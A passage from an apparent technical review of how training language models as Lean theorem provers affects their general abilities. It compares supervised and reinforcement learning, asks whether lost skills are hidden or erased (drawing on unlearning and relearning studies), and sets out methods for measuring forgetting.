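Dividing by the gain in mathematics also makes the index misleading. The supervised model without thinking has a higher average score than the one with thinking on the same tests (29.0% against 21.1%), but its index is far worse (−250.2 against −41.2) because it learned less mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide, and they support the more modest claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics did little harm to anything Huan and colleagues tested.

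They also compared the trained models' individual word choices with the base model's. When they asked for a resignation email, training had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reinforcement model's reply and 158 in the supervised model's. Many of the 158 were words like "wait", "alternatively" and "check", which suggests that the supervised model was treating the email like a hard mathematics problem. This is a flaw, but it doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to write an email.

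### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why the two kinds of training differ. They think that forgetting depends on how far training shifts a model's answers on the new task, and that reinforcement learning shifts them less.

They measure the shift with KL divergence. It is small when the trained model still gives the base model's usual answers about as often as before, and large when those answers have become rare. For a prompt x, it is

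KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) log [π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives the reply y, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the trained model. Shenfeld and colleagues average this over prompts from the new task.

For example, suppose a base model proves a theorem by induction 40% of the time and by algebra 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. After one kind of training, it uses induction 72% of the time and algebra 18%. After another, it uses induction 2% of the time and algebra 88%. Both trained models now succeed 90% of the time, but the KL divergence is about 0.51 for the first and 1.79 for the second, because the second rarely uses the base model's most common proof. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, the second model will usually have lost more of its other abilities too, and a tester could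 predict this from the KL divergence without testing them.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of different settings. As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task, their scores on older benchmarks barely changed. The supervised models also improved at the new task, but their older scores fell, most steeply in mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers.

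To study KL divergence itself, they took a small network that could tell odd digits from even ones and recognize clothing, and trained it further on digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. A curve based only on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

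Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse, explaining between 34% and 58%. One of these counted changes more heavily if they mattered more for the old task, roughly as the matrix H does in the quadratic formula for forgetting. That formula is an approximation for small changes, and it evidently isn't reliable over a whole training run.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. On this account, supervised training does harm when its examples differ a lot from what the model would have produced, and isn't harmful in itself.

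Reinforcement learning avoids such examples because the model writes them. In the theorem example, suppose that the trainer throws away the failed attempts and trains on the rest. Induction proofs still outnumber algebra proofs by four to one, as they did before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to

π<sup>†</sup> = argmin KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>), taken over the available policies π that always succeed

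In other words, it finds the solution closest to the starting model among all those that succeed every time. The theorem measures KL in the opposite direction from their predictor, but this hardly mattered in the digit experiment, where the reversed version explained 93% of the forgetting. More importantly, real neural networks don't generally meet the theorem's conditions.

Measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. On instruction-following prompts, their model trained with reinforcement learning had a KL divergence of 0.019 from the base model, compared with 0.283 for the supervised model without thinking.

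### Why a model's own attempts matter

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their training tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answer, as it can a Lean proof.

After supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 percentage points on Countdown but lost an average of 36.4 points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and safety. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points on Countdown and lost none on the other tests.

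They tested conversation too, with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's replies win against GPT-4's:

| Model | Before training | After supervised training on Countdown | After reinforcement learning on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5% | 0.4% | 34.6% |

This is strong evidence that a model can get much better at a narrow, machine-checked task and still chat about as well as before. It also shows that the wrong kind of training on the same task can completely spoil a model's replies.

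Chen and colleagues then looked for the part of reinforcement learning that protects a model's general abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 without that penalty, and this evidence suggests that leaving it out may not have reduced the prover's general abilities much.

Fresh data mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. This procedure is essentially expert iteration, which many prover developers already use, so a prover trained mostly this way could keep more of its general abilities than one would expect from supervised training.

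To explain the result, Chen and colleagues treat a model's possible outputs as a probability distribution with two peaks, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. Supervised training adds probability to the new examples and takes some of it from the old peak. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts the new-task peak towards the target. In their simulation, supervised training reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning left it largely intact. But when they moved the new task far enough away, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

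*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-hill model mathematically. In this model, supervised training on new data alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's weight to zero. An objective resembling reinforcement learning barely changes the old behaviour, but the proof assumes a training target that explicitly includes it. A reward for valid Lean proofs doesn't include conversation, so this result doesn't cover a prover trained on that reward alone.

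### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments have weakened the explanation and narrowed the conclusion. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) suspected that earlier researchers had used settings that made supervised fine-tuning look bad. They repeated the experiment where Chen and colleagues had found that supervised training caused the most forgetting, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned general knowledge, but changed the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) and the batch size. Supervised training then did as well as reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

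In another case, where the new task was tool use, gentler training settings lowered the score on that task by about 1 point but prevented a loss of more than 9 points elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned its task less well. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate for supervised training that was 50 times their rate for reinforcement learning. The two methods aren't comparable step for step, but their supervised model might have kept more of its general abilities with a lower rate.

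Good settings didn't remove the difference everywhere. On questions from the US bar exam, supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities. A method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

Supervised training on Lean proofs doesn't have to ruin a model's general abilities, but developers have to look for settings that preserve them. When Joshi and colleagues trained models on science questions and chose the supervised training settings by the score on those questions alone, they gained 2.2 more points on the questions and lost 7.1 more on other tasks. A team that tunes a prover only for theorem proving would probably make the same trade without noticing.

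KL divergence also predicts forgetting less well than the digit experiment suggested. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across their models and tasks. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier abilities than the supervised one, even though its outputs had moved further in KL. Training on a model's own attempts may well reduce forgetting, but a small KL can't be the whole reason.

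The most useful of these tests for provers is a repeat of the controlled experiment by Huan's group. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on almost the same mathematics problems, and did the same with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google. These are some of the scores in percent, where higher is better:

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement | Gemma, before | Gemma, supervised | Gemma, reinforcement |
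|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| ToolUse (function calls) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

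Reinforcement learning also did some damage in the repeat, though supervised training again did far more. In the original experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning had improved on every test. This time, Qwen became worse at following instructions, calling functions and refusing harmful requests. Gemma, trained on the same problems, became better at calling functions, and its refusals hardly changed.

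The planning gain also shrank. Huan and colleagues reported a rise from 10.7% to 65.4%, while Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3% before training and 66.1% after. Most of the original gain probably came from how the base model answered the test or how the software scored it, and a smaller part from better planning. Gemma's planning score fell by about 4 points.

Some of the supervised scores probably overstate the loss. Both supervised models scored 0.0% on a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, where guessing would earn something, so they must have failed to give answers that the software could read. Cheng and colleagues capped these replies at 4,096 tokens, and a model that has learned to reason at great length may have reached that limit before answering. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that most of the forgetting showed up on tests where the model writes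 its own reply, while scores on fixed-choice tests stayed fairly stable.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results for reinforcement learning by how it changes a model's strategies. Training makes the strategies that earn rewards more common, including on tasks outside the training set. Performance on those tasks improves if they need the same strategies and drops if they need different ones. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. But training didn't only narrow its choices, since about 13% of its responses used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model.

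If this is right, whether planning or tool use survives proof training depends on which habits that training rewards. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes a prover that learned when to search a library and when to run a program. Those habits could plausibly carry over to other tools, but a prover that writes each proof in one go doesn't practise them.

### From informal mathematics to Lean

Most provers go through a lot of supervised training before reinforcement learning, and some get no reinforcement learning. *REAL-Prover* (2025) describes a prover that learned only by supervised training and outputs Lean tactics without English reasoning. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes preparing a prover for reinforcement learning by training it on verified proofs from two existing provers, with explanatory comments in English.

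Reinforcement learning can preserve only the abilities a model has when that training begins. Goedel-Prover-V2 had nearly stopped calling functions by then, so keeping it close to its starting point would not preserve function calling. This is the main reason to doubt that the favourable results carry over to provers, because those results come from experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to a general model.

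A second problem is that Lean may be a long way from what a general model normally writes. In the idealized setting of Shenfeld and colleagues, it's possible to calculate the smallest shift that would make a model succeed every time. Suppose that the model already proves a theorem with probability p. Throwing away its failures multiplies the probability of each successful proof by 1/p, so

KL(π<sup>†</sup> ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) = log(1/p)

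For a theorem that the model proves half the time, this is about 0.69, and for one that it proves once in 10,000 attempts, it is about 9.2. Even training that changes the model as little as possible must change it much more when its first attempts at Lean almost always fail, and the simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning also starts to cause forgetting in this case. The prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* had already made the harder move into Lean and solved about half of its training problems when reinforcement learning began, so that stage may have needed only a modest shift.

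The length of training also matters. Huan and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning after 140 steps. A model could easily keep its conversational skills for that long and still lose them over the much longer training that a serious prover gets.

Direct measurements of how Lean training affects other reasoning are mixed. The result that best supports this view is Yuan and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's short answers improved. In that case, learning to write formal proofs seems to have helped with informal mathematics, or at least not to have harmed it.

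Liang and colleagues, however, found that a distilled Kimina-Prover declined modestly on ordinary competition problems. This prover had learned by imitating a larger one, and Chen's and Shenfeld's groups would expect that kind of training to do harm. It still kept most of its ability, so the result is only weak evidence against the view that general abilities survive.

Translating informal problems into Lean statements is a useful test of whether a prover still understands ordinary language. Yang and colleagues report that specialized provers struggle to write formal definitions from English descriptions, and suspect that long training on proofs eroded this skill. But *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that Meituan's prover outperformed leading general models at such translation. Meituan trained it to translate as well as to prove, and mixed in general data. The result shows that one model can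 have both skills, but not that the ability to translate would have survived proof training alone.

For now, a prover's training history is probably the best clue to which general abilities it kept. A prover that spent a long time imitating tactics without explanations is the most likely to have lost the ability to converse. One that began as a capable chat model, reasons in English before each proof and learned mostly from its own attempts has a good chance of still being able to talk, plan and use tools. Training history is a weak clue to persuasion and self-knowledge, because the benchmarks in these experiments measure very little of either.

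## The view that lost abilities are hidden and recoverable

After supervised fine-tuning, Goedel-Prover-V2 could hardly call functions, but training on 100 more examples restored most of the skill. Recovery from so few examples is hard to explain if the earlier training had erased the skill. Proof training may instead mostly change how a prover responds and leave its old abilities latent in the weights.

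### How function calling came back

The 100 examples had little in common with the function-calling test. Each one that Chung and colleagues used showed a model searching Lean's library for useful theorems and then writing a proof, and its search requests used a different format from the test's function calls. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Correct function calls | Correctly makes no call |
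|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the starting model | 85.7 | 80.0 |
| Prover after supervised fine-tuning | 5.4 | 95.8 |
| The same prover, plus 100 examples | 78.4 | 21.7 |
| The same prover, plus 1,000 examples | 78.2 | 36.3 |
| The same prover, plus 18,000 examples | 75.3 | 49.2 |

Chung and colleagues argue that if the skill had been erased, it would have returned gradually as they added examples and wouldn't have carried over to unfamiliar tools. They also found that some blends of the prover with Qwen3-32B mentioned tools long before they could call them.

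The flat scores beyond 100 examples are weaker evidence than they look. To keep total training roughly similar, Chung and colleagues trained on the 100 examples 128 times and on the 18,000 once. So 100 different examples were enough, but the prover may still have needed a fair amount of training on them. Qwen3-32B, the prover's own starting model, also wrote the tool-using part of every example.

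Retraining didn't restore the whole skill. The retrained prover usually called a function even when none of the available ones suited the request. It seems to have gone from never calling functions to nearly always calling one because every training example included a search. Even with 120,000 examples, it scored only 67% on correctly making no call.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Chung and colleagues had no comparable model that had never been able to call functions. Such a model might also have learned a lot from 100 good examples.

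### Why scores can collapse while knowledge survives

Researchers had seen similar recoveries in general models. In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that a language model infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference without erasing the model's abilities. They recovered some lost abilities by rewording prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data. The same year, Samyak Jain and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on artificial tasks and found that the changes were fairly superficial and easy to reverse. In 2025, Junhao Zheng and colleagues used invented biographies to show that brief training on a few old examples could restore facts a model seemed to have lost. They called this apparent loss "spurious forgetting". *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists another study in which performance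 declined mainly because models had become worse at following instructions.

Newer experiments explain how this can happen. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers, such as hometowns and employers, came from one half of the possible answers for group A and from the other half for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the same training went on, and then slowly declined. Group A never reappeared in the training data, so the model can't have learned those facts again.

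To see what had happened, they looked at the scores that the model gives to possible answers before it picks one. For each old fact a, they split the change in these scores after t steps into two parts:

z<sub>a</sub>(t) − z<sub>a</sub>(0) = c(t) + v<sub>a</sub>(t)

Here c(t) is the average change over all the old facts of the same type, and v<sub>a</sub>(t) is the part specific to fact a. For example, suppose the model scores Boston 5, Lyon 4 and Denver 3 as someone's hometown, and Boston is right. Fine-tuning on people from cities like Lyon then adds 3 to Lyon's score for everyone. The model now answers Lyon, but it still scores Boston above Denver, so the fact isn't gone. Subtracting the common change gives Boston the highest score again.

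When Palit and colleagues subtracted c(t) in their experiment, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. They removed the single strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. Although the edit undoes part of the fine-tuning, one direction is a very small part of a large matrix, so most of what the model needed to recall those facts must have survived elsewhere in the weights.

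Something similar may happen to a prover that answers a greeting with a theorem. Proof training could have pushed all its replies towards Lean, hiding its ability to chat but leaving that ability mostly intact. More proof training probably wouldn't reverse this, because Lean proofs have many patterns in common. OLMo recovered by itself only when the new facts were arbitrary, and the old facts stayed hidden when the new ones had a pattern that helped the model guess the answers.

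### How long an ability stays hidden

The slow decline matters more for provers, because their training is long. To measure it, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on a whole artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own output. But when those rules appeared in the text they were given, the models still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. They lost this ability too, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

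Luo and colleagues think that the two losses come from different movements in the weights. Training pushes steadily against the unwanted output, so after t steps at learning rate η the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Nothing pushes for or against the hidden knowledge, but random differences between batches of data keep jostling the weights. Random steps partly cancel out, so this movement grows only as η√t. The times needed to suppress a behavior and to erase the knowledge behind it therefore depend on the learning rate in different ways:

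t<sub>suppress</sub> ∝ 1/η  and  t<sub>erase</sub> ∝ 1/η<sup>2</sup>

At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take 10 times as long and erasure 100 times as long. Both predictions held for the models at the three learning rates that Luo and colleagues tried.

The same two stages appeared in real language. A model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French broke down only after about step 100. When French returned to the training data, the model recovered it immediately if the breakdown hadn't started, and relearned it significantly less well if it had.

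On this account, how much of a prover's lost general ability is hidden rather than erased depends on how far its training went. A low learning rate should keep abilities recoverable for much longer, and so should staying close to the original weights. A penalty for moving away from those weights delayed the erasure and sometimes prevented it. But the models tested were small and mostly learned a narrower version of what they already knew, whereas Lean is partly new material for a general model. Nobody has found the point at which training would start to erase a 32-billion-parameter prover's abilities.

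### Attempts to erase knowledge on purpose

Proof training damages other abilities only as a side effect. Unlearning researchers try to remove knowledge deliberately, usually because it is dangerous, and have found this surprisingly hard.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with a strict definition of removal. Consider the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this fact, then the weights it produces should give no clue to which year is right. In symbols,

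I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) its weights afterwards. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated one. If the untrained facts come back as well, they must have been in the weights all along. The measure is

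recovery rate = A<sub>unlearned</sub> / A<sub>original</sub>

where each A is a model's accuracy on the untrained facts after the same retraining.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining also worked when they tried to make facts especially hard to find by training the first half of the network to store a set of birthdays and the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays rose from 35% to 83% after retraining.

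The results were different for random birthdays that the whole model had learned in ordinary fine-tuning, where two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, as Jain and colleagues had found, and that these are easier to reverse. For a prover, this might mean that knowledge from pretraining is very hard to remove, while the chat assistant behavior that developers add later is easier to lose.

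Even if deliberate erasure fails, accidental erasure may still succeed. Unlearning methods usually make small, targeted changes and are designed to leave the rest of the model unchanged. Proof training can go on for much longer without any such protection, and in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the lasting damage came from long training.

This method also works only for facts. As Deeb and Roger point out, it's hard to divide a skill like coding into parts so that learning one doesn't help a model learn the others. The same is true of conversation and planning.

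### The relearning test

A tester can instead measure how quickly a model relearns a skill. The idea comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who memorized lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself learning them again. In 1885 he introduced a measure called savings:

Q(t) = (L − L<sub>t</sub>) / L

L is the time it takes to first learn a list, and L<sub>t</sub> is the time it takes to relearn it after a delay t. The savings are 0.5 if relearning takes half as long as the original learning, and 0 if it takes the same time.

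Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show what this number means under a simple assumption. Suppose memory strength grows in proportion to study time, at a rate ν. Learning the list builds up a strength of νL, and after the delay a fraction f(t) of it is left. Relearning has to supply the rest, so

νL<sub>t</sub> = νL − νL f(t)

and therefore Q(t) = f(t). The savings are exactly the fraction of the memory that survived, however strong it was to begin with.

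The assumption fits Ebbinghaus's own results well. Learning a set of lists from scratch took him 1,270 seconds, and his savings after one day were 0.337. When he had already spent about 1,286 seconds on the lists the day before, the formula predicts that he would need another 837 seconds to finish learning them, and he needed 863. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, a modern repeat of his main experiment, learning a list took about 31 repetitions. Relearning took 16 after 20 minutes and 28 after a month, by which time the savings had dropped to about 4%.

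According to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), researchers first used relearning to measure forgetting in neural networks in 1989. For a prover, the number of training examples can stand in for time. Testers usually can't watch the starting model learn to converse for the first time, so they need a control, meaning a similar model that never had the ability:

saving = 1 − N<sub>prover</sub> / N<sub>control</sub>

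Suppose the control needs 10,000 examples of conversation to reach a certain score, and the prover needs 400. The prover would need 96% fewer examples (1 − 400/10,000), which would be strong evidence that something useful for conversation had survived proof training.

A 96% saving in examples wouldn't mean that 96% of the ability had survived, because models don't generally learn in proportion to the number of examples. The saving also depends on the target score. At a lower target, the same control might need 500 examples and the same prover 300, a saving of only 40%. Testers should therefore report the whole learning curve for both models, or at least the savings at several target scores.

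### Finding a fair control

Deeb and Roger object to relearning tests mainly because the tests usually lack a reliable baseline. A prover that learns to chat from 400 examples might be recovering an old ability, or 400 examples might be enough to teach any good language model to chat.

This is why the control has to match the prover in size and general skill. For the same prover, the saving would have been 20% if the tester in the example had chosen a stronger control that needed only 500 examples, and 99.6% with a weaker one that needed 100,000.

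Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control until the two gave almost the same output, even on Korean text. Ordinary tests would no longer have detected any ability in Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

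Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the control, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. Developers who want a truly narrow prover could similarly train a new network only on a finished prover's proofs. The new network would have few opportunities to pick up abilities that don't show in the proofs. Provers distilled into an existing general model, such as the smaller Kimina-Prover, don't have this advantage.

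Controls like these are practical for small models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes how to build one by repeating the same training with only the target facts left out. Doing this for Qwen3-32B would mean repeating an enormous pretraining run without any conversation in the data. It also isn't clear what to leave out. Novels, interviews and web forums are full of conversation, and a model that had never seen any would probably be worse at English in general, so it would no longer match the prover in general skill.

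Testers can avoid the problem by using facts or skills they have invented. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, took the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B and made up 576 facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. One version of the model learned the fact, a control version saw both words equally often but never together, and a third version learned a wrong answer. All three then learned roughly 3,000 other facts, which weakened the first version's memory of the original fact. Zhou then taught all three the right answer.

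The version that had once known a fact relearned it about 0.7 updates sooner than the control, or about 18% of the roughly four updates it took to learn a completely new fact. The version with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice with the same question doesn't seem to explain the result.

An 18% saving is far smaller than the 96% in the invented example. The facts were so easy to learn that there was little to save, and single facts may not be a good guide to broad skills. The first version also hadn't forgotten everything, although its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what it still remembered. Still, the experiment suggests that a recovery can look much less remarkable when compared with a careful control.

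### When forgetting is real

Some losses do seem to be permanent. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes models that lacked the capacity to hold both old and new knowledge. These models either forgot a lot or failed to learn the new task, and a penalty that protected the old knowledge reduced forgetting only by making them learn the new task less well. Among models pretrained to the same level of performance, larger ones forgot less. Other things being equal, permanent losses are therefore more likely in small provers than in large ones.

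Even where scores recover, the repair may have taught the model something new. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small correcting network to models fine-tuned on narrow tasks. The repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5% of their performance on the narrow tasks. The network added about 0.13% more parameters and also worked on models fine-tuned for tasks that were new to it.

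Much of this gain is probably a recovery of hidden abilities, since such a small addition can't contain everything a language model knows. But Tang and colleagues trained the repairs on general questions with the correct answers, so some of the gain could come from that training. Attaching a similar network to the untouched base model would help to settle this. If the base model's scores also went up, the repairs must be adding abilities as well as recovering them.

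Prompts avoid this problem because they don't change the weights, but they can fail to reveal abilities the model still has. In one test from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), neither special prompts nor examples in the prompt restored what Yi-6B had unlearned, but retraining brought its score back to 78.2, close to its original 78.9. Prompts may work especially poorly on provers, given how badly Goedel-Prover responded to the English hints from Yuan and colleagues.

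### Telling recovery from new learning

If an ability is only hidden, the prover should need far fewer examples to relearn it than a matched control, and it should regain things that the examples don't teach. If proof training has erased the ability, the prover should learn at about the same rate as the control and gain only what the examples can teach.

Function calling partly meets the second condition for a hidden ability, since examples from Lean restored the use of other tools. But a capable model that had never called a function might also generalize from one tool to many. Testing such a model after it was given the same 100 examples would settle the question. If it also scored close to 78%, the recovery that Chung and colleagues found would look like ordinary learning, but if it stayed near 5%, hidden ability would be by far the better explanation.

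A developer about to train a new prover could use Zhou's design to supply the missing control. Before proof training, the developer would teach the starting model to use half of a set of invented tools. Afterwards, they would teach the prover all of them and compare the two halves. Both halves would be in the same model, so size and general skill would match exactly. Repeating the test on copies saved during training would also show when real erasure begins. The result would probably understate how much survives from pretraining, because Deeb and Roger found that knowledge from fine-tuning was easier to remove.

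The edit that Palit and colleagues used on OLMo may be the most informative test for provers that are already public. The weights of both Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Qwen3-32B are available, so anyone with enough computing power could remove the strongest direction of the weight change between them and then try to chat with the edited prover. If it chatted normally, it couldn't have newly learned to do so, because the edit uses no examples of conversation. If it still replied in Lean, the ability might be gone, or proof training might have hidden it in a way that removing one direction doesn't undo.

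## How to compare conversation and planning before and after training

A tester can check the competing views by giving the same questions to the starting model, to copies saved during proof training and to the finished prover. Each view implies a different result, so people who disagree about provers could agree on the test in advance. If training removes an ability, the score should fall and stay low whatever prompt the tester uses. If training leaves the ability intact, the score should hardly change. If training only hides the ability, the score should be low with ordinary prompts and much higher with better ones.

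If a prompt restores good answers, the model never lost the ability. But a tester who can't find such a prompt may not have tried enough of them, and a relearning test is then a better way to tell whether the ability is hidden or lost.

### Giving each version a fair chance

Using the same prompt for every version is unfair, because a prompt that suits a chat model may be unlike anything in a prover's training data. Jackson Harmon and colleagues ran into this problem in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, which compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from. Models specialized in programming seemed to have forgotten a lot when prompted as if they were chat models, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format.

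The comparison is fairer if testers put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each version of the model. For example, a tester could write ten prompts for each version, try them on 100 practice questions and keep the best. The real test should then use new questions, since the best prompt's practice score is partly luck. Running one common prompt on every version is also useful, because the results are closer to what an ordinary user would see.

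Even a good prompt gives a shaky picture of individual questions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,365 easy science questions and 32 prompt formats, which differed in their wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. The measure of interest was reliability, which is 1 if the same questions turn out to be hard in every format and 0 if the formats have nothing in common. For one format, reliability ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, depending on the model. Averaging over several formats helps. If one format has reliability g, then n similar formats have

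g<sub>n</sub> = ng / (1 + (n − 1)g)

so four formats would raise 0.65 to about 0.88.

Copies of a model saved partway through training show when a change happened. Chung and colleagues could tell that Goedel-Prover-V2 lost function calling during supervised fine-tuning only because they had a copy from before reinforcement learning. Outside testers depend on developers to release such copies.

If a prover was trained from a model already specialized in mathematics, that model may have lost some general ability before any training on Lean proofs. The tester should then also include the original general model. Adding a few Lean theorems to the questions is a useful check, because the prover ought to beat its starting model on them. The theorems should come from areas familiar to the prover, since *LAMP* (2026) notes that specialized provers do worse in unfamiliar ones.

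### How a habit can look like a loss

Chat models rely on a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Without it, even a good chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Developers may have trained the prover on a different layout, so giving it the starting model's template could be as unhelpful as giving it none. The tester should try both layouts on both models.

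The prover may also answer ordinary questions in Lean. Suppose someone asks how many days there are in three weeks and gets this:

```lean
example : 3 * 7 = 21 := by decide
```

The prover interpreted the question correctly and found the answer, but its reply is a poor contribution to a conversation. The tester therefore needs separate scores for whether the reply contains the right answer and whether it is a sensible reply.

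Models that specialize in programming already do something similar. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, some put their answers inside Python code, and others gave a number when the instructions called for the letter of an option. The scoring software often couldn't read these answers, so the measured amount of forgetting depended heavily on how the software extracted them. Showing the model examples of the right format can help, but examples with real content may also teach it how to behave. Harmon and colleagues suggest examples that show only the format, which would be safer in tests of honesty or refusals.

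Output limits can cut off a long chain of reasoning before the answer, as may have happened in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens, which was enough for all of them to finish, but two mathematics models could handle only about 4,000. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave six leading general models 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, with a separate budget for the whole task. No single limit is right for every prover, so a tester can raise the limit until hardly any replies hit it, and should report how many still do.

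Contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, is harder to fix. It can inflate a starting model's scores, and if proof training then weakens the memorized answers, the drop will look like a loss of skill. A developer who mixes general data into proof training, as Meituan did, might also include test questions by accident, which could hide a real loss. Fresh or private questions are the best protection.

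The official answers can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The review found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. If a prover gives one of these wrong answers before training and the correct answer afterward, it will be marked down and appear to have lost knowledge.

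### Counting losses and gains separately

An average score can hide a lot of forgetting, because new successes cancel out new failures. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting (F) is the share of questions the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Backward transfer (BT) is the share it got wrong before and right afterwards.

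Suppose a tester gives 500 questions to a starting model and a prover, with these invented results:

| | Prover right | Prover wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model right** | 280 | 120 |
| **Starting model wrong** | 30 | 70 |

The score falls from 400 out of 500 (80%) to 310 (62%). This drop of 18 percentage points is the difference between F, which is 24%, and BT, which is 6%.

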